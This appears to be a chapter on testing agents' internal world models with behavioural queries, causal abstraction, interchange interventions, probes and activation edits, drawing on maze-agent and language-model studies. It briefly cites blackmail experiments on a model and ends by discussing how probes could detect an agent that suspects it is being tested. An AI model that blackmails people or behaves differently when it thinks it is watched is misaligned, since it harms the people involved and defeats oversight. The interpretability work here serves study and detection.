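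### From a recoverable model to a represented one

*General agents contain world models* proves that a program can compute the environment's transition probabilities from a general agent's policy, though the title suggests that something inside the agent represents the environment. Richens and colleagues infer that the policy encodes a world model, and that no training method can produce a general agent that hasn't learned one. They add that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan, or support deeper claims about what the agent knows.

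Suppose the robot with the button uses a lookup table with one row for each value of k. Each row gives the robot's first step: right for 0, 1 and 2, and left from 3 upwards. An analyst can work out from these rows that the door opens about 30% of the time, but no row contains that number. A second robot stores the number 0.3 and calculates the odds each time. Changing one row of the table would change one answer, whereas changing the stored number to 0.6 would change the second robot's answers to many questions. The two robots answer every query the same way, so only evidence from their internals could tell them apart.

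Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, which rules out a separate row for each. This is a good argument, as with Block's machine, that an agent competent at all those goals can't be a table. But the proofs use only a small number of goals for each transition, and a much simpler agent could handle these. It would store one number for each of the 2,000 combinations in the test environment, use that number to choose the first step, and then wander at random. This agent contains a transition table but couldn't use it to find its way to the next room.

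Other critics doubt that agents need internal models at all. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model, so a robot can keep looking at its surroundings instead of storing a description of them. The either-or queries are a partial answer to Brooks, because the robot has to commit with its first step, before it has seen the door respond to any press, and so can't get the probability by looking. Many everyday tasks allow an agent to look first, and the theorem doesn't imply that an agent needs a world model for those.

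Richens and colleagues criticise two older arguments for internal models. The first comes from representation theorems in decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's, which prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. But an analyst may be able to fit beliefs and utilities even to an agent that picks every action at random and has learned nothing about its environment. The second is the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby (1970), often summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". According to Richens and colleagues, it shows only that a regulator of a certain kind doesn't act at random, and the "model" could be a rule that prescribes the same action in every state.

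Richens and colleagues avoid these problems in their own theorem by measuring the agent's success in the real environment, so the analyst recovers the truth about the environment and not just a description that fits. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent with false beliefs. To cover that case, they assume instead that the agent acts consistently with its own world model, apart from a limited failure rate. The analyst can then use the same queries to recover the agent's model, whether or not it is true.

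Suppose the robot steps right for every k up to 5 and left from 6 upwards, as it should if the door opens 60% of the time. An analyst who knows that the true figure is 30% might conclude that the robot is mistaken about the door. But the robot might instead have the right probability and calculate the odds badly. A different kind of query can help to decide between these explanations. A robot that works with a probability of 0.6 should prefer one opening to three failures in a row, because their probabilities would be 0.6 and 0.064. One that works with 0.3 and calculates correctly should prefer the three failures. The more kinds of query produce answers that fit a probability of 0.6, the less plausible it is that each answer comes from a separate error in calculation.

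## Checking a behavioural model against the agent's internals

An analyst with access to an agent's network can read and change every weight and every activation (the number a unit produces for a given input). This can settle questions that behaviour alone cannot, such as whether the robot at the button looks up its answers or calculates them from a stored probability. But the weights and activations aren't labelled with what they represent. To claim that "floor type" in a behavioural model corresponds to something in the network, the analyst has to identify which activations represent it and show that changing them has the effect the behavioural model predicts.

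### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define what it takes for a behavioural model to match an agent's internals. They treat the agent's network as a structural causal model with one variable per unit, and compare it with the analyst's simpler model. An alignment connects the two by giving each variable of the simpler model a separate group of units, with no overlap between groups, and a rule that translates the group's activations into a value of the variable. The alignment ignores any units outside these groups.

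The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result. One is to intervene on the network and translate the outcome. The other is to translate the intervention and carry it out in the simple model:

```
translate(network after intervention i)  =  simple model after translate(i)
```

The equation has to hold for every intervention on the network that has a counterpart in the simple model. Behavioural tests are enough to check a model with only an input and an output, such as F → T, because it doesn't describe the units in between. Checking a model that includes a variable in the middle requires internal evidence.

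### One interchange intervention

The standard test is an interchange intervention. The analyst runs the network on a base input and a source input, copies some activations from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run finish. Because the copied activations come from a real input, the analyst knows what they should correspond to in the simple model, whereas arbitrary numbers might not correspond to anything in it.

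Take an invented third agent in the grass-sand maze of Déletang and colleagues. In its training, the pill was a reward on grass and a penalty on sand, so it learned to go to the pill on grass and to the other arm on sand. With F for the floor, R for the pill's side and T for the terminal state, the behavioural model is:

```
T = R                if F = grass
T = the other arm    if F = sand
```

The analyst suspects that a group of units, G, encodes the floor type and nothing else. In the base run, the floor is grass and the pill is on the left, so the agent goes left. In the source run, the floor is sand and the pill is on the right, so the agent also goes left. The analyst copies G's activations from the source run into the base run at every step, because the floor stays in view. If the suspicion is right, the agent should behave as if it were on sand with the pill on the left and go right,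 which it did in neither run.

But the agent would also go right if G held only the pill's side. Other sources are needed to separate the possibilities:

| Source maze (base: grass, pill on the left) | G holds only the floor | G holds only the pill's side | G holds both | G holds neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand, pill on the left | Right | Left | Right | Left |
| Grass, pill on the right | Left | Right | Right | Left |
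| Sand, pill on the right | Right | Right | Left | Left |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the simple model's prediction. Over all 16 pairs of base and source, the hypothesis that G holds only the floor scores 100% if it is true and 50% in each of the other three cases. If the source is always identical to the base, the swap changes nothing, and the measure is just the simple model's accuracy at predicting the network's behaviour.

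The test is weaker for DeepMind's agent A, whose choice depends on the floor alone. Copying an entire layer would make A follow the source's floor, just as copying a group of units that encoded only the floor would. A perfect score would show that the copied units encode the floor type, but not whether they also encode the pill's side.

In one small example, Geiger and colleagues could test every possible swap. The task is to look at two pairs of shapes and decide whether the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. They set a network's weights by hand so that it checks each pair separately and then compares the results. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two. The network and the simple model gave the same output every time. Trained networks usually have too many possible inputs for this, so analysts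 test a sample and report the accuracy.

Trained networks also tend to spread a piece of information over many units that carry other information too. The analyst can then transform the activations with a reversible map such as a rotation, swap one of the new coordinates, and map the result back.

### A maze network studied from outside and inside

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, collected both behavioural and internal evidence about one agent. Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent to find cheese in random mazes, always placing the cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

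To model the agent's behaviour, Mini and colleagues used 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner divide at a "decision square". The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, which is therefore the accuracy of always predicting success. A logistic regression was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance increased.

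If the agent took the most efficient route, the straight-line distance to the cheese would not affect its behaviour once the number of steps was accounted for. The role of straight-line distance in the regression therefore suggests the agent responds to cheese that looks close. However, leaving this distance out lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%, and its correlation with the number of steps is 0.89. The regression also describes only associations. Mini and colleagues illustrate the effect of more steps with two mazes that keep the other distances fixed, but they are more cautious about whether the straight-line distance has an effect of its own.

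For the internal part, they examined a layer about halfway through the network, whose activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid. They looked at pictures of these channels and picked out 11 in which the high values moved with the cheese. They then performed interchange interventions in 200 mazes, replacing the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze. This changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

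The channels must carry something besides the cheese's position, because otherwise the second figure would be zero. The 40% is not an interchange intervention accuracy, because the move towards the cheese at the decision square may be the same when the cheese is in a new place, and the count includes changed actions whether or not they lead towards that place.

A further test measured the average change in action probabilities over all open squares in 30 mazes:

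| Channels copied | Cheese in the same place | Cheese placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Copying the cheese-tracking channels still produces about 70% of the effect when the cheese has not moved. Mini and colleagues call the result somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's position. They add that the average does not show whether the changes were concentrated at a few pivotal squares.

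They also edited the channels directly. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to 5.5 often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the agent's action probabilities along the direct route to it. The average in 13 × 13 mazes was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

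These are probabilities per step, not success rates. If the geometric mean is 0.695 on a ten-step route, the agent has a 0.695¹⁰, or about 2.6%, chance of following the route without a detour. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese. The edits worked less well for targets far from the route to the top-right corner.

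In another experiment, Mini and colleagues computed the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, and it often behaved as if there were no cheese. Adding the difference had no effect. This suggests the difference encodes where the cheese is, not how strongly the agent is drawn to it.

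The interventions support including the cheese's position as a variable in a model of this agent, because the network represents that position and its actions depend on it. They do not identify which part of the network determines whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner, the choice the regression was meant to predict.

### The belief-action gap in a language-model agent

Information in a network's activations need not control what the agent does. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in GPT-OSS-20B, using a text grid similar to that of Arghal and colleagues. The agent must fetch a key to open a locked door on the way to its goal.

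The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict facts about the grid from the model's activations. Before the model began to reason, the probes predicted whether the agent had the key and whether the door was open with 100% accuracy in states they had not been trained on. They predicted the agent's position to within one square in 95.5% of cases. After the model had reasoned, accuracy fell to 89.5% for the key, 88.6% for the door and 60.8% for the position.

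The belief-action gap measures how much value the agent gives up by not choosing the best action for the state of the grid as decoded by the probes:

```
gap  =  highest expected value of any action  −  expected value of the chosen action
```

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, although the decoded state became less precise. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with the available information without making that information more precise.

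The values in this formula are uncertain because the researchers inferred them from the agent's choices. The fitted model predicted only 29.2% of new choices before reasoning and 45.2% after it, while random guessing among four moves would get 25%. The researchers also fitted separate models for the two stages, so part of the fall may reflect a change of scale. Three decisions provide simpler evidence. In each, the agent tried to walk into a wall, although it correctly reported that the way was blocked when asked separately.

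To find out what controls the choice, the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning and forced it to pick a move at once. In one test, they first added a sentence that called the second most probable move correct. The table sorts the results by how probable the model's eventual move already was at that point:

| Probability of the eventual move before the edit | Forced choice switched to the suggested move |
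|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or higher | 62.5% |

The bottom row is based on 40 interruptions, so its Wilson interval runs from 0.47 to 0.76. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases overall. In another test, the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. The model assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move from the decision that supplied the prompt.

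They then edited activations over the last 12 tokens of the reasoning. A readout from these activations predicted how decided the model was, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a prediction from the length of the reasoning. The edits had much less effect than the text:

| Activation edit | Choice moved to the intended action |
|---|---|
| Adding a direction associated with that action | 3.6% |
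| Adding a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Swapping in a small part of the activations from another run | 0% |
| Swapping in all the activations for the 12 tokens, at the best layer tested | 20.8% |

The text edits show that the written reasoning strongly influences the model's choice at that moment. They don't show which facts about the grid the model uses, because the added sentence states an answer. The model also had to answer immediately. In the blackmail experiments of Macar and colleagues, where the model could continue reasoning, handwritten sentences changed its final decisions very little.

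These particular activation edits did not reliably control the move, but Okcu and colleagues stress that the model might still use the information. The readout measured how decided the model was, not which move it favoured, so its success did not show that the activations encoded the move in an easily editable form. The largest swap also covered only 12 of the roughly 1,500 tokens in a typical reasoning trace, at one layer, and the model could still draw on the rest. An added sentence, by contrast, affects every layer. The researchers had no activation edit known to work in this model, so they could not check whether their method would have detected control if it existed.

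### Several explanations for one network

A simple model can have perfect interchange intervention accuracy even if the network computes its answer differently. Suppose one layer of the invented maze agent has a unit for the floor and a unit for the pill's side, and later layers combine them to choose an arm. Swapping the floor unit gives perfect accuracy for a model in which the agent has not yet chosen an arm.

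A second analyst claims that this layer already contains the decision. This analyst's map keeps the pill's side but replaces the floor with a new coordinate, the arm that the agent will choose. The map is reversible, because the chosen arm and the pill's side together determine the floor. Here is one swap of the new coordinate:

```
base:    grass, pill left      →  arm = left,   pill = left
source:  grass, pill right     →  arm = right,  pill = right
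swap:    arm = right, pill = left
mapped back to the two units:     sand, pill left
result:  the agent goes right, as the second model predicts
```

The second model also scores 100% over all 16 pairs, but the analyst's map calculated the decision, which the layer did not contain. The swap even set the floor unit to "sand" when both mazes had grass. A rotation could not have calculated the decision, because the chosen arm depends on the combination of floor and pill and is not a linear function of the two units.

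Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general version of this result. If the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
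- Every layer has some pattern of activations that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues also matched algorithms to networks that could not do the task. In one task, a language model reads about two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and has to name the recipient. The algorithm's single inner variable is the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, they reached 100% accuracy on networks with random weights. The largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but their most flexible map was almost perfect before training started.

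The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but a search may not find it. In the task with two pairs of objects, one algorithm stayed at about 50% even with a flexible map. The researchers attribute this to the map's limited capacity.

Sutter and colleagues also cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who found that many algorithms can be aligned with the same network. Some of these algorithms may be compatible, for example if one merges two variables that another keeps separate. The two models of the maze agent are incompatible, because the agent has already chosen an arm at that layer in one model but not in the other.

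### Restricting the map

The simplest remedy is to limit the kind of map in advance. With linear maps, the 410-million-parameter model came close to a perfect match only when fully trained, roughly in line with its ability to do the task. But there is growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, so a linear map may miss a variable that the network does encode. The dilemma in the paper's title is that flexible maps can find an algorithm in almost any network, but restricting them depends on an assumption about how networks store information.

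A second remedy is to repeat the whole search on an untrained network of the same design. If the match is as good there, it comes from the map rather than from what the agent learned. Testing maps of increasing complexity also helps, because a match found with a simple map is more informative than one that needs a complex map.

Sutter and colleagues point to proposals from an earlier debate about probes, which faced the same problem. Researchers suggested controlling for a probe's capacity to memorise, measuring how its accuracy depends on its complexity, or favouring probes with a short description. According to Sutter and colleagues, the researchers never agreed on a solution.

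The maze study by Mini and colleagues is less exposed to this objection because each cell in a channel corresponds to the matching part of the maze, and they did not train a map to produce the result they wanted. However, they chose 11 of the 128 channels by eye, so the comparison with randomly chosen channels matters.

Analysts can also look for an intervention for which rival explanations predict different results, as in the experiment with the two agents in the corridor. For the invented maze agent, the analyst could freeze the floor and pill units at this layer, then disrupt the later units that combine them. If the agent can no longer choose the right arm, it still needed those later units to make the decision.

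### When behaviour is enough

A black-box model is enough to predict what an agent will do in situations the analyst can reproduce. Agent A follows the floor in the grass-sand maze wherever the pill is. Finding units that track the pill would not change this result, though it would show that A registers the pill's position but does not use it there. Similarly, the push test can show that an agent remembers a cue internally without showing which units store it.

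Internal evidence can change the diagnosis of a failure. A language-model agent that walks into a wall appears not to have noticed it. But if the agent's activations contain the wall's position, describing the grid more clearly may not help, and the developer should look at how the model gets from that information to a move. Similarly, when the maze network runs to the corner, reading its cheese-tracking channels would help show whether it failed to detect the cheese or detected it and went to the corner anyway.

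Internal evidence can also distinguish agents that behave identically in every available test, such as the two robots with the button. An analyst could train a probe to detect from the activations whether an agent suspects it is being tested, even when its written reasoning does not mention this. But accurate detection would not show that the suspicion affects the agent's behaviour. To test that, the analyst would have to swap the relevant activations between suspicious and unsuspicious runs of the same scenario and see whether the agent's decision changes.
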